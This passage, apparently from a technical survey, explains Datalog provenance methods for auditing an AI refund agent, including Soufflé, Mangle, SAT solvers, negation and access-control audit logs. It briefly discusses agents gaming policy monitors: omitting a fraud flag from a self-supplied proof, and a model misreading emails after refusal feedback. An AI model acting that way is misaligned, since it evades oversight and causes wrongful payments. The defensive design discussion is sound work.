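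Even one entry per fact can take a lot of memory if the engine stores it inefficiently. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) describes an experiment in which each fact carried its immediate premises as extra data. This increased memory use by a factor of up to 100 on a small program with 2,000 facts. The paper's method stores much less.

### Soufflé: two numbers for each fact

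Zhao and colleagues built their method into Soufflé, an engine that compiles Datalog to C++. Soufflé stores two numbers with every fact: the number of the rule that derived it and the height of its shortest known proof tree. Base facts have height 0. The height of a conclusion is one more than the greatest height among its premises, so the engine can compute it as part of the rule. With the two extra columns, r4 becomes:

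```
authority(P, r4, max(H1,H2)+1)  :- delegates(Q,P,_,H1), authority(Q,_,H2).
```

The underscores stand for the rule numbers of the premises, which the calculation ignores. When the engine derives a fact that it already has, it compares the heights. If the new proof is shorter, its rule number and height overwrite the old ones; otherwise the engine discards it. On the refund program, the result is:

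| Derivation | Height | Kept at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| authority(ann) by r3 | 1 | yes |
| authority(bo) by r4 | 2 | yes |
| authority(ann) by r4 | 3 | no |
| refund_ok(o17) by r1 | 1 | yes |
| refund_ok(o17) by r2 | 3 | no |

Soufflé can overwrite a recorded rule and height because it divides a program into parts and completes each part before it starts the next. Round-by-round evaluation therefore doesn't always find the shortest proof first. Soufflé would compute everyone's authority first and then apply the two rules for `refund_ok`. If it tried r2 before r1, it would store r2 and height 3, then replace them with r1 and height 1, and the record would no longer show the order of events in the run.

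To explain a fact, Soufflé looks up the fact's rule number and searches the stored facts for premises that fit that rule and have smaller heights. For `authority(bo)`, it looks for someone who delegated to Bo and whose authority has a height below 2, and finds Ann. It then repeats the search for `authority(ann)`, whose rule is r3, and reaches f4. Since the heights fall at every step, the search can't go round the delegation loop.

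Several choices of premises may pass the test. If another manager, Cy, had also delegated to Bo, both proofs of Bo's authority would have height 2 and use r4, so the two stored numbers would match both. Soufflé returns whichever proof it finds first. Zhao and colleagues accept any proof of minimal height, which is reasonable for a debugging tool. An auditor who wants to know whose delegation the engine relied on would need more than the two numbers.

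The overheads are modest. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Doop, a program with about 850 rules that works out which objects the variables in a Java program can refer to. On a set of standard Java programs, Doop derived up to 27 million facts. Storing the two numbers increased running time by an average of 27% and memory use by 45%. In the largest run, time rose from 23 to 29 seconds and memory from about 1.3 to 1.8 gigabytes. In theory the extra work can grow quadratically, because the engine may have to lower the height of each fact many times, but Zhao and colleagues found that this rarely happens in practice.

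Rebuilding a proof took less than a millisecond per node on average, but full proof trees were too large to build. Some were more than 200 levels high, and the number of nodes grew by a factor of about 1.47 per level. At that rate, a tree of height 200 would have around $10^{33}$ nodes. Soufflé therefore shows a few levels at a time and lets the user choose which branch to open next. The method minimises proof height to reduce the number of these steps.

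For order o17, this choice means that Soufflé keeps the damage proof and drops the approval proof, so the explanation it can give rests on the model's reading of an email. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method would also work with measures other than height, such as the number of nodes, provided that the value of a conclusion can be computed from those of its premises, is never smaller than theirs, and has a lower limit. They left other measures to future work, but an auditor could use one to prefer proofs that avoid model judgements. Suppose f2 has a weight of 1,000, the other base facts have a weight of 0, and each rule application adds 1. The damage proof then has a total of 1,001 and the approval proof has a total of 3, so the engine would keep r2.

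### Mangle: search afterwards or record everything

Mangle's *Provenance* documents mgwhy, a tool that explains facts derived in Mangle, a dialect of Datalog. The tool's two modes illustrate the basic choice.

In simple mode, the default, the engine stores nothing extra, and mgwhy computes an explanation only when a user asks about a fact. It works backwards through the finished set of facts, looking for a rule whose head matches the fact and for stored facts that satisfy the rule's body, then does the same for each derived premise. In full mode, a recorder attached to the engine captures every derivation while the program runs. Full mode can also explain aggregates, such as a customer's total spending, by listing all the facts that went into the total.

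For each step, mgwhy prints the rule, the values of its variables and the premises, down to the base facts. It can also write the proof out as Datalog facts. Shortened a little, the damage proof would look like this:

```
proves(p1, refund_ok(o17)).
uses_rule(p1, r1).
premise(p1, 1, p2).
premise(p1, 2, p3).
edb_leaf(p2, delivered(o17)).
edb_leaf(p3, damage_report(o17)).
```

Here `edb_leaf` marks a base fact. (Mangle has another kind of leaf for facts that a rule requires to be absent.) With proofs in this form, a reviewer can examine them with the same language that produced them. Two rules are enough to collect the base facts under any proof:

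```
rests_on(P,F)  :- edb_leaf(P,F).
rests_on(P,F)  :- premise(P,N,S), rests_on(S,F).
```

If the shop stores a proof for every refund, a query over `rests_on` finds all refunds whose stored proof uses a damage report entered by the model. A similar pair of rules over `uses_rule` finds every stored proof that applied r4. The witness sets in the previous section needed special facts to identify the rules, but a proof already includes the rules it applied.

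The short names p1 to p3 stand for longer identifiers. Each is a 128-bit hash that Mangle computes from the rule, the conclusion and the identifiers of the premises' proofs. Identical parts of proofs therefore get the same identifier and appear only once. If 500 refunds depend on Bo's authority through Ann, all 500 proofs can refer to a single proof of that authority.

To limit its search, mgwhy by default returns one proof and stops at a depth of 64, marking anything deeper as partial. This would cut off a 200-level proof from Doop, but a refund policy is unlikely to come near the limit. The tool also abandons any branch that returns to a fact it is already trying to prove higher up. For o17, a request for three proofs should therefore produce only two, the damage proof and the approval proof, because every other proof goes around the loop.

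In simple mode, Mangle searches for a rule that could have produced a fact, but the run may have produced it in another way. Mangle's description of the output as showing which rule fired is therefore slightly misleading in this mode.

### Listing every witness set with a SAT solver

One proof is sometimes not enough. If the reviewer finds that the customer's lamp was never damaged, she will want to know whether the refund had any other ground. She can answer that one question by removing f2 and evaluating the rules again, but to see all the grounds at once, she needs a method that lists them.

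Calautti and colleagues do this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. They start from the fact to be explained and collect every rule application that could help derive it. For o17, this includes all five rule applications and all nine facts in the database. In a larger shop, the collection would leave out other customers' orders, because no proof of this refund can use them.

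From this collection, they build a formula whose solutions are proofs in compact form. Each fact has a variable that is true if the proof includes the fact, and there are further variables for the rule applications and the links between facts. The formula requires the following:

- The proof includes the fact to explain, and every other fact in it serves as a premise for something.
- Each derived fact in the proof has exactly the premises of one rule application.
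- The links form no loop.

Each fact has only one set of premises, so the solutions correspond to the unambiguous proof trees. For o17, these are the damage tree and the approval tree.

Suppose the solver returns {f1, f2} first. The method then adds a condition, called a blocking clause, that excludes this set:

$$\neg f_1 \lor \neg f_2 \lor f_3 \lor f_4 \lor f_5 \lor f_6$$

The next solution must leave out f1 or f2, or include at least one of the other four facts. The solver returns {f3, f4, f5}, and the method blocks that set too. On the third attempt, the solver reports that no solution exists. A reviewer can then conclude that the refund has no third ground among the unambiguous proofs.

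Calautti and colleagues tested the method on a laptop with databases of 26,500 to 44 million facts, explaining 100 randomly chosen answers for each database. In most scenarios, collecting the rule applications and building the formula took seconds, nearly all of them spent on collecting. For one program analysis, run on databases of 3.4 and 6.8 million facts, these steps took between half a minute and a minute. The largest databases took longer. Once the formula was built, most further witness sets took less than a millisecond each to find. The tests stopped after 10,000 witness sets or five minutes per answer, so they don't show how long a complete list would take for answers with very many witness sets.

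An older method by Elhalawati, Krötzsch and Mennicke computes all witness sets at once, including those from ambiguous proof trees. The SAT method was consistently faster in a comparison on two groups of programs. On the largest database of medical terms, 41 of 100 runs of the older method hit the five-minute limit. Restricting the SAT method to unambiguous proof trees does not make the problem easier in theory, but it keeps the SAT formula small because one node can represent every occurrence of a fact.

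*Datalog Fact Explanation Using Group-SAT Solver* (Charoensit, Carral and colleagues, 2025) also uses a solver from this family, and allows an explanation to contain rules as well as facts. Including rules appeals to an auditor for the same reason as adding rule identifiers to the witness sets.

Checking witnesses is easier for a reviewer who cares only about minimal ones. *Below and Above Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) proves that testing whether a set is a minimal witness takes only polynomial time, even for recursive programs. But there can still be too many minimal witnesses to list. Suppose authority passes through 20 stages, and at each stage one person delegates to two deputies, who both delegate to the next person. The 80 delegations give more than a million routes from the first person to the last, and each route is a separate minimal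 witness.

### Circuits and top-k methods

A circuit avoids writing out such lists by representing provenance as a network of additions and multiplications in which later steps reuse earlier results. About 100 operations are enough to represent all million routes through the 20 stages of delegation. A reviewer can substitute values into a circuit just as they can into the series. Zhao and colleagues credit Deutch, Milo, Roy and Tannen with an algorithm that builds circuits during Datalog evaluation, but note that it had no practical implementation and offered no way to explore the result as a readable explanation.

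Top-k methods keep a fixed number of the best proofs. The user describes the proofs of interest before the run, and the method rewrites the program to track only those. Zhao and colleagues implemented one such method in Soufflé and compared it with their own. Both took about three minutes on the same set of program analyses and used the same amount of memory. The top-k method must rerun the program for each new question, whereas their own method can use Soufflé's two numbers to answer any question after one run.

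That is a serious drawback for debugging, because programmers don't know in advance which result will look wrong. It matters less for a policy engine, because the agent's proposed action identifies a result that a reviewer may later ask about. When the agent proposes to refund o17, that result is `refund_ok(o17)`, and the engine could request the best two proofs at that moment and log both grounds for the refund.

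### Recording and reconstruction compared

The methods differ in how much they store while the program runs and how much they leave for later:

| Method | Stored during the run | Work at review | Result for o17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soufflé | rule number and height of each fact | search for premises | the damage proof |
| mgwhy, simple mode | nothing extra | full backward search | one proof, or both on request |
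| mgwhy, full mode | every derivation | assembly from the recording | one proof, or both on request |
| SAT solver | nothing extra | formula and repeated solving | both witness sets |

Computing any part of an explanation later requires the facts and rules as they stood at the time of the decision. Suppose Ann leaves the shop in April and someone deletes f4. A backward search in May will not find the approval proof for a refund made in March. If the damage report is also gone, the search will find no proof at all, so the reviewer will at least notice that something is missing.

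Facts added later are more dangerous. Suppose that, unlike in the log for o17, Bo approved the refund an hour after the agent paid it, and someone deleted the mistaken damage report that afternoon. A search that evening finds the approval proof, in which every step is valid, but it explains a payment at 09:04 by an approval that did not exist until 10:04. A proof recorded at the time of payment would have contained f1 and f2. To reconstruct proofs safely, the shop has to keep the old database state and the old version of the rules, which also takes storage.

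Even with a perfect copy of both, the search may return a proof that the run did not use. Any valid proof is enough if the reviewer only wants to know whether the policy permitted the refund. But a different proof could mislead her if she wants to know which rule the run used to allow the payment, for example because r1 contained an error that week and the shop must report every payment made under it.

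A recorded derivation answers that question, but readers can infer too much from it. A log entry that names r1 shows that the engine applied r1 to f1 and f2. It does not show that the engine would have blocked the payment without the damage report, and for o17 the engine would have allowed the payment anyway.

Recording every derivation would meet both needs, but as the example of the 1,000 people shows, the number of derivations can grow much faster than the number of facts. For a refund agent, it seems sensible to record one proof for each decision and preserve the facts and rules behind it. The recorded proof is small and easy to check. If one of its facts later turns out to be wrong, the reviewer can reconstruct other proofs from the preserved data, and this extra work is needed only for the decisions in doubt.

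### Explaining many decisions at once

Reviewers often start with a batch of decisions. A shop that made 10,000 refunds in March can't have someone read 10,000 proof trees, most of which will differ only in the order number.

Dachselt and colleagues, who work on the Nemo engine, combine proofs of the same form into a summary proof tree, in which each node holds a set of facts instead of a single fact. For all refunds permitted by r1, the root would hold the permissions, one child would hold the deliveries, and the other would hold the damage reports.

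One of the two ways a user can ask for a summary is to select some facts and let the system find the largest upper part that their proofs share. For two refunds permitted by r2, the summary might stop at the approvers' authority, because one approver is a manager and the other a delegate. If r1 permitted one refund and r2 the other, the proofs differ at the first step, so the summary is just the root.

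The user can instead specify a form of proof, restrict what may appear at its nodes, and ask for all the facts derived in that form. A reviewer who doubts Ann's delegation to Bo could draw the approval proof, allow only `delegates(ann,bo)` at the relevant node, and get every refund whose proof matches.

To answer such a query, Nemo groups facts by the step of the run in which it derived them. It goes through the requested form from the leaves to the root and collects the facts that fit at each node, using only premises from earlier steps. It then goes back down and removes the facts that do not contribute to any match. The step numbers prevent circular explanations, much as Soufflé's heights do.

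Dachselt and colleagues tested this on six rule sets that derived between 20,000 and 22 million facts. On five of them, queries took less than 0.7 seconds on average, even where they returned hundreds of thousands of answers. On the sixth, a medical ontology with larger proofs, queries took 1.7 seconds on average and 7.2 seconds at most. The alternative, computing every fact's proof tree and comparing each one with the query, failed to finish within ten minutes on four of the six. Dachselt and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the summaries helpful.

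Summaries also help with aggregates. If a rule grants a refund to anyone with at least 100 earlier orders, each permission depends on all the orders that the engine counted. A summary puts those orders into one node instead of giving each its own branch, as an ordinary proof tree does.

The answers reflect only the derivations that Nemo used in the run. If Nemo derived the permission for o17 by r1, a search for refunds that depended on Ann's delegation will not return o17, which is correct because o17 doesn't need the delegation. But a search for refunds based on damage reports will return o17, although Bo's approval would have been enough. So if the shop discovers that its model misread customers' emails throughout March, the shop can use this search to list the refunds to examine. To find out which of them the policy would still have permitted, the shop must remove the doubtful reports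 and evaluate the rules again.

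## Permissions that depend on missing facts

So far, every condition in the refund policy has required a fact to be present. Many permissions also require something to be absent. A shop may pay a refund only if there is no fraud hold on the order, for example, or only if nobody has objected. Suppose the shop now separates the right to a refund from the payment itself:

```
r5  pay(O)         :- refund_ok(O), not fraud_hold(O).
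r6  fraud_hold(O)  :- placed_by(O,C), flagged(C).

f7  placed_by(o17,dee).
```

(These replace the earlier r5, r6 and f7, which the shop has dropped.)

The customer, Dee, placed order o17. The database contains no `flagged` facts, so r6 derives no hold and r5 derives `pay(o17)`. The payment still needs the damage report or Bo's approval, but now it also depends on a fact being absent from the database.

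### Negation and the closed world

The condition `not fraud_hold(o17)` holds if the engine cannot derive `fraud_hold(o17)`. This again relies on the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, as *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) notes, missing facts are unknown rather than false. The shop could then pay Dee only if somebody had recorded that there was no hold.

The closed-world assumption is riskier in r5 than in r1 to r4. If nobody enters a damage report, the shop refuses a refund it may owe, and the customer will probably complain, but if nobody enters a fraud flag, the shop pays the refund and the customer has no reason to complain. The shop may therefore need a complete list of flagged customers even if it can tolerate some missing damage reports.

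The engine also has to apply the rules in the right order. If it tried r5 before r6, it could pay a refund that r6 would have put on hold. Stratified negation prevents this. A program is stratified if each predicate can be assigned a level so that the head of a rule is never below a predicate in its body, and always above any predicate the body negates. In the refund program, `pay` has level 1 and everything else has level 0. The engine completes level 0 first, then treats `fraud_hold` like stored data while it applies r5.

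Some policies have no such levels. Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, discusses an approval policy that contains this loop:

```
approve(X)  :- eligible(X), not blocked(X).
blocked(X)  :- high_risk(X), not cleared(X).
cleared(X)  :- audit(X), not blocked(X).
```

If an application is eligible, high-risk and under audit, the rules block it unless they clear it, and clear it unless they block it. The well-founded semantics, a standard way to interpret such programs, leaves `approve`, `blocked` and `cleared` undefined. It first derives what would hold if every `not` succeeded, which gives all three conclusions. It then derives what holds even if all three are true, which gives none of them, because every `not` now fails. Repeating the two steps changes nothing, so the conclusions stay possible but unproved. The stable model semantics, the main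 alternative, gives two answers, one in which the rules block the application and one in which they clear and approve it.

An auditor could not say whether the policy in this example permitted the approval. The data are complete, so more records would not necessarily help. The fault is in the rules, so a permission policy should be stratified. Soufflé enforces this. Zhao and colleagues allow a rule to negate a predicate only if that predicate is not part of such a loop.

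### What positive witness sets leave out

The reviewer could try to explain `pay(o17)` as before, by collecting the base facts in its proofs and ignoring the negated condition. She would get the same three witness sets as for `refund_ok(o17)`: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4, f5} and {f3, f4, f5, f6}. None of them shows that the payment depended on Dee's record. If the shop deleted the fraud check from r5, the sets would not change.

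They also no longer guarantee the conclusion, as they did without negation. Adding f7 and `flagged(dee)` to {f1, f2} removes the payment.

Thapa and Staab (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog*, prove that this loss of information is general. Two programs can have the same minimal sets of supporting facts and still depend on different facts. They also measure a conclusion's robustness by the smallest number of insertions and deletions of facts that would reverse it. For `refund_ok(o17)` that number is 2, because the refund has two separate grounds. For `pay(o17)` it is 1, because adding `flagged(dee)` reverses the conclusion however many grounds the refund has.

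### Explaining a missing hold

*Why(-Not)-Provenance for Datalog with Negation* (Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues, 2026) extends why-provenance to rules of this kind. It replaces the proof tree with a justification graph, whose nodes can be missing facts as well as present ones. The premises of one rule application are still enough to explain a present fact, but explaining a missing fact requires one failed condition from each rule application that could have derived it.

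The database now contains four names, so r6 could derive a hold on o17 in four ways:

```
fraud_hold(o17)  :- placed_by(o17,o17), flagged(o17).
fraud_hold(o17)  :- placed_by(o17,ann), flagged(ann).
fraud_hold(o17)  :- placed_by(o17,bo),  flagged(bo).
fraud_hold(o17)  :- placed_by(o17,dee), flagged(dee).
```

The first is nonsense, since an order can't place an order, but plain Datalog doesn't know that. Choosing one condition from each line gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. In the last line, `placed_by(o17,dee)` is true, so only the missing flag can block it. In each of the other three lines, both conditions fail and either will do. That leaves $2^3 = 8$ valid explanations, of which this is one:

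```
no fraud_hold(o17)
├── no placed_by(o17,o17)
├── no placed_by(o17,ann)
├── no placed_by(o17,bo)
└── no flagged(dee)
```

Each of the eight explanations for the missing hold can be combined with any of the three witness sets for the refund, so `pay(o17)` has 24 witness sets. If the database had 10,000 names, the number of explanations for the missing hold alone would have 3,010 digits.

A reviewer cares about one missing fact, `flagged(dee)`, which is in all eight explanations. The explanations include other missing facts because Bogaerts and colleagues want each witness set to guarantee the conclusion in other databases too. For example, the order would be on hold if Ann had also placed it and been flagged. The guarantee covers only databases with the same names. If someone adds a customer called Eve, records that she placed o17 and flags her, the order goes on hold, although all four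 missing facts in the explanation are still missing.

*PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018), which handles negation but not recursion, draws a single graph instead of listing the combinations. The graph shows every failed rule application and, under each, all of its failed conditions. For the missing hold, it contains four failed applications and seven missing facts. One failed condition is enough to block an application, so the graph represents all eight explanations.

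Thapa and Staab's approach comes closer to what a reviewer wants. They let the user declare some facts fixed and consider changes only to the rest. Nobody doubts who placed order o17, so the reviewer can fix the `placed_by` facts. Two minimal conditions for the payment remain:

$$\{f_1, f_2, \neg\mathrm{flagged(dee)}\},\quad \{f_3, f_4, f_5, \neg\mathrm{flagged(dee)}\}$$

Even these conditions leave out f7, the fact that Dee placed the order, because it doesn't help permit the payment. But f7 is why Dee's flag matters and Eve's doesn't, so a reader of the log would need it too.

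### Loops that explain an absence

A justification graph may contain a cycle, provided that the cycle contains only missing facts. Suppose Ann loses her post and somebody deletes f4. Ann and Bo still delegate to each other, but neither now has authority. Bo lacks it because he is not a manager and only Ann, who has no authority, delegated to him. Ann lacks it for the same reason, since she is not a manager either and only Bo delegated to her.

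This explanation is circular but good, because the two delegations cannot create authority that neither person has from elsewhere. Bogaerts and colleagues therefore accept an endless chain of missing facts but not one of present facts. In one of their examples, a network has no path from node e to node a. The explanation is six missing links, which separate d and e from the other three nodes.

Bogaerts and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of present and missing facts is a witness set is NP-complete under both the well-founded and the stable semantics. The problem is already NP-complete without negation, so negation does not raise its complexity class. Some explanations are infinite when written out as trees, but the proof shows that each has an equivalent graph of polynomial size. Such a graph is easy to check under the well-founded semantics. Every step must follow the rules,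 every leaf must agree with the database, and no loop may contain a present fact.

For a stratified policy, the two semantics give the same explanations. For other programs, explanations under the stable version can stop at a derived fact instead of continuing to the database. In *Why-Provenance for Datalog with Negation*, Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues propose a replacement that stays closer to the stored facts. Testing a witness set then becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-complete.

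### Recording a failed lookup

An engine can avoid all these combinations by recording only that it looked for a fact and did not find it. Mangle does this. When its explainer reaches a negated condition, it looks up the fact in the finished database and, if the fact is missing, adds an absence leaf to the proof:

```
pay(o17)                       by r5
├── refund_ok(o17)             by r1
│   ├── delivered(o17)         f1
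│   └── damage_report(o17)     f2
└── no fraud_hold(o17)         looked up, not found
```

This takes one lookup, however many names the database contains. If the shop stores its proofs as facts, the reviewer can search for absence leaves, but she needs new rules for it, because the earlier `rests_on` rules collect only facts that were present:

```
rests_on_absence(P,F)  :- absence_leaf(P,F).
rests_on_absence(P,F)  :- premise(P,N,S), rests_on_absence(S,F).
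```

A failed lookup proves absence only if the engine has already derived every fact of that kind. Stratification guarantees this, because the engine derives all `fraud_hold` facts before it uses r5. In a program like Thapa's loop, a fact could be missing only because the engine had not determined whether it was true.

The lookup, like any later reconstruction of a proof, must use the database as it stood when the agent acted. If a software fault let the payment through while Dee had a flag, and the fraud desk then removed the flag, a later search would return a valid proof for a payment the policy prohibited. Mangle's explainer does not yet cover rules with time annotations and marks the affected proofs as partial.

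An absence leaf for `fraud_hold(o17)` also doesn't show why there was no hold. If the shop had imported the order without its customer, f7 would be missing, r6 could not derive a hold, and the leaf would look exactly the same. A small change to the policy fixes this:

```
r5  pay(O)  :- refund_ok(O), placed_by(O,C), not flagged(C).
```

The proof now includes f7 as an ordinary leaf and `flagged(dee)` as an absence leaf, which is the explanation the reviewer wanted. An order without a customer no longer gets paid. The rewrite is safe only if each order has a single customer, because otherwise one unflagged customer would be enough to release the payment.

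### Why an action was refused

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's proposed actions with Datalog rules and returns a denial trace or a feedback message when the rules block one. Because these rules derive reasons to block, an ordinary proof can explain a refusal. The refund policy derives permissions instead, so a payment is refused when `pay` is not derived.

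Why-not provenance covers permissions that depend on missing facts. Lee and colleagues point out that asking why a fact is missing is the same as asking why its negation holds. Bogaerts and colleagues use this equivalence to define why-not provenance, with an adjustment for undefined facts, and prove that testing its witness sets is also NP-complete.

Suppose the fraud desk had flagged Dee before the agent tried to pay. Only one application of the original r5 could produce `pay(o17)`. Its first condition, `refund_ok(o17)`, is met, so its second must fail. It fails because there is a hold, since Dee placed the order and is flagged. The refusal has a single witness set, containing two facts that are present, f7 and `flagged(dee)`.

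Another order, o18, has arrived and its customer has no flag, but it has neither a damage report nor an approval. The refusal in this case depends on those missing facts. The explanation must show that r1 fails because the damage report is missing, and that every way of using r2 fails too. Ann and Bo have authority, so for them only the missing approval can block r2.

Köhler, Ludäscher and Zinn prove in *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) that when a policy has no negation or recursion, every refusal can be traced to missing base facts. The remedy is then always to add facts. A fraud check introduces negation, so the remedy may instead be to remove a fact, such as Dee's flag.

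A list of everything that failed is seldom a useful message. In Soufflé, the user chooses a rule and values for its variables, and the engine marks which conditions hold. If the user asks about o18 and picks r1, Soufflé shows that `delivered(o18)` holds and `damage_report(o18)` doesn't. Soufflé's documentation calls automatic explanations of missing facts technically infeasible. That seems too strong, since PUG produces them for programs without recursion. A better reason to have the user choose, given by Zhao and colleagues, is that a missing fact can have infinitely many failed proofs and the engine can't determine which one matters to the user.

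A system could instead report the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. For o18, that means adding one fact, either a damage report or an approval by Ann or Bo. Finding the smallest change is hard in general. Thapa and Staab prove that deciding whether a given number of changes is enough can be NP-complete even without recursion. For example, a rule might release a batch of payments only if no two of them conflict. Finding the fewest payments to withdraw is then the vertex cover problem, a standard hard problem on networks. If three payments all conflict with one another, two must be withdrawn.

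Sending such a message back to the agent can also cause problems. The model itself enters damage reports, so telling it that `damage_report(o18)` is missing could make it more likely to interpret the customer's email as a report of damage. It may be safer to tell the agent only that the action was refused and show the explanation only to the reviewer.

### Spending limits and other totals

Suppose the agent may refund at most €500 to any one customer in a month. Dee has already received refunds of €120, €200 and €90 in March, and refunding order o17 would add €60. The new total would be €470, so the refund is within the limit.

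The earlier total of €410 depends on all three refunds, so a proof has to list them all, as Mangle's full mode and Nemo's proof graphs do. Dachselt and colleagues note that one such step can depend on thousands of facts. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) attaches provenance to the values inside a row as well as to the row itself. A total can then include a record of how each amount contributed, so a reviewer can remove one refund and see the new sum.

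Even a complete list is not enough to show that Dee stayed under the limit. If one of the three refunds were an error, the total would fall and the payment would still be fine. But a refund missing from the list could be a problem, because one more payment of over €30 would have put Dee above the limit. An upper limit therefore depends on the absence of facts, as r5 does, even though its rule contains no `not`.

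Minimum requirements, such as the rule that grants a refund after 100 earlier orders, don't depend on missing facts, because an additional order could not invalidate the result. If a customer has 102 orders, any 100 of them satisfy the rule. There are 5,151 ways to choose 100 orders from 102, so listing all the orders the engine counted is more practical than listing every minimal witness.

Nemo can express the negation `not fraud_hold(O)` as a total, by requiring that the number of matching holds is zero. The evidence for that count is an empty list. As with negation, the engine must finish deriving facts before it counts or sums them. The refund limit must therefore add up stored records of earlier payments. If it added up the `pay` facts that the same rules are still deriving, the program would no longer be stratified.

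Datalog works with sets, so an engine that added up only the amounts would count two refunds of €90 once. Dachselt and colleagues avoid this by adding over whole rows, in which the order numbers keep the two refunds distinct.

### What the engine searched, and when

A present fact can come with its own record, such as Bo's signed approval. A missing fact has none, so the log has to describe the search instead. Suppose the policy engine works with a copy of the fraud desk's list made at 08:00, and the fraud desk flags Dee at 08:30. A log entry for 09:04 that reads "no flag on Dee" is false. An entry like this one is true:

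```
no flagged(dee)
  searched   fraud desk's list, copy made at 08:00
  coverage   all registered customers
  looked up  09:04
```

*Determination Provenance* (Hellerstein, 2026) describes a formal counterpart to the line on coverage, called a "sealing" commitment. It declares a set of events complete at a particular point in a system's history, and later decisions can rely on that declaration. The declaration has no meaning apart from the point at which someone made it. For the refund agent, the fraud desk would have to declare its list complete as of 08:00.

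Time also matters for totals. Suppose two agents each check a €60 refund for Dee at the same moment. Both find a total of €410, so both are allowed to pay, which brings Dee's total to €530. Each proof is valid for the database it used, and only the times in the log show what went wrong. The shop could prevent the overpayment only by delaying the second check until it had recorded the first payment.

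Letting the language model decide what a missing record means is risky. *ClosureBench* (2026) gives models incomplete records and an explicit instruction on how to treat missing facts. Several models answered correctly when the instruction didn't affect the answer but made mistakes when it did. They had particular trouble when some kinds of fact were complete and others weren't, as in a shop with a complete fraud list but incomplete damage reports.

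The search tool can also fail to return a relevant record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a search has a second match. When the tool showed one record and only mentioned that there was another, most of 36 earlier agents acted on the one they could see. Listing both records stopped most of them. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never acted. But no model can look into a second record if the tool gives no sign that it exists. If the shop has two customers called Dee and the lookup returns only the one without a flag, the log will contain a failed search for a flag on the wrong person. The log should therefore identify the customer by account number and include the exact query.

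## Agents whose actions are checked against Datalog rules

A policy engine that checks the refund rules before each payment does much the same job as a server that decides whether a user may open a file. Access-control researchers have used Datalog for such decisions for more than twenty years. Some also proposed keeping the proof of each decision as evidence, so the refund agent's developers can borrow from existing designs.

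### Proofs as log entries

DeTreville (2002), in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, extended Datalog with the operator `says`, which shows who made a statement. Computers exchange signed statements, and each incoming statement carries its sender's name. It has no effect on the receiver's decisions until a local rule accepts it. The shop could use two such rules. (Binder uses cryptographic keys as names, but plain names are easier to read.)

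```
damage_report(O)  :- refund_model says damage_report(O).
approved(P,O)     :- P says approved(O).
```

In the original refund program, f2 looks like any other base fact. The damage proof now ends in `refund_model says damage_report(o17)`, so the reviewer can see that the claim came from the model. If the shop stops trusting the model's reports, it can delete the first rule.

A Binder server grants a request only if it can derive a permission, and DeTreville describes the derivation as a proof that access should be granted. The client can build the proof and send it with the request, so the server only has to check it. This is safe because Binder has no negation. A client can't gain access by withholding statements, and a proof built from a few statements stays valid when the server has others. But for the same reason, Binder can't express that somebody has revoked a statement. DeTreville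 considered adding expiry dates or requiring a fresh copy of a statement for each use. The shop's fraud check does use negation, so an agent that supplied its own facts could get Dee's payment through by leaving out the flag.

*Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2007) describes SecPAL, a related language with a syntax close to English. The software translates SecPAL policies into Datalog with constraints, and evaluation always ends if the policies meet some simple syntactic conditions.

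Binder and SecPAL use derivations to make decisions. Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, proposed storing the proofs as log entries. In their design, an application can reach a protected resource only through a small trusted program, the kernel. For a refund, it would work like this:

1. The application sends the kernel the order number and a proof that the policy permits the payment.
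2. The kernel logs the proof and makes the payment.
3. The kernel signs a receipt that links the request to its result, such as a transaction number, and logs the receipt too.

The receipt is useful because a proof of permission doesn't show that the payment went through. A type checker verifies the proof, either before the application runs or when the request arrives. The application may search for a proof by any method, since a faulty one fails the check. An auditor therefore has to trust only the kernel and the checker.

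The log can also expose bad rules. Vaughan and colleagues imagine a file system with a mistaken rule that lets users overwrite any file they may both read and append to. Anyone who exploits that rule leaves a proof containing it in the log.

Their system can also simplify proofs. In one example, the proof for a request contains two users' signatures, but the second isn't used to reach the conclusion. Simplification removes it, and the auditor can hold the first user accountable. The stray signature in the original proof may still point to a fault in the application. This kind of simplification does less than a search for minimal witnesses, since it would leave f6 in the looped proof of the refund, where every step uses its premises.

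Vaughan and colleagues left several practical problems open, including proof size, expiring signatures, and the logging of failed attempts. *AURA*, by Jia, Vaughan and colleagues, presents a full programming language for this approach, with a prototype type checker and interpreter.

If the refund agent had to supply the proof itself, the log would show which reason it gave. But an agent reacting to the threat of a bad review could still submit the approval proof.

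### From an agent's run to an event graph

Whether an agent's email is safe can depend on what the model read before writing it. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore lets its rules refer to the history of the run.

The history consists of events, which are messages, tool calls and tool results. Some events are actions, meaning they affect the outside world or are sensitive for another reason. FORGE holds back each action until it has evaluated the policy.

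Events have a partial order, called happens-before, which Palumbo and colleagues adapt from Lamport's work on distributed systems. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

- The same agent, user or tool produced both, in that order.
- The first is a message or tool result that an agent received before it produced the second.
- The first is a tool call and the second is its result.
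- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

When several agents work at once, two events may have no order at all, which a log with one line after another would hide.

FORGE stores the possible influences as a graph of events, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. In the policy, `depends_on(E,F)` means that event E may depend on event F. The software around the model creates these edges by linking each message the model writes to everything in the history that the model received.

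Wang and colleagues left out edges that only mean "came after". An edge in FORGE usually also means that the earlier event was available to whatever produced the later one, but it doesn't show that the model used the earlier event. FORGE adds an edge to a user's message from the last message the user saw. Palumbo and colleagues call this edge a convention rather than a causal claim.

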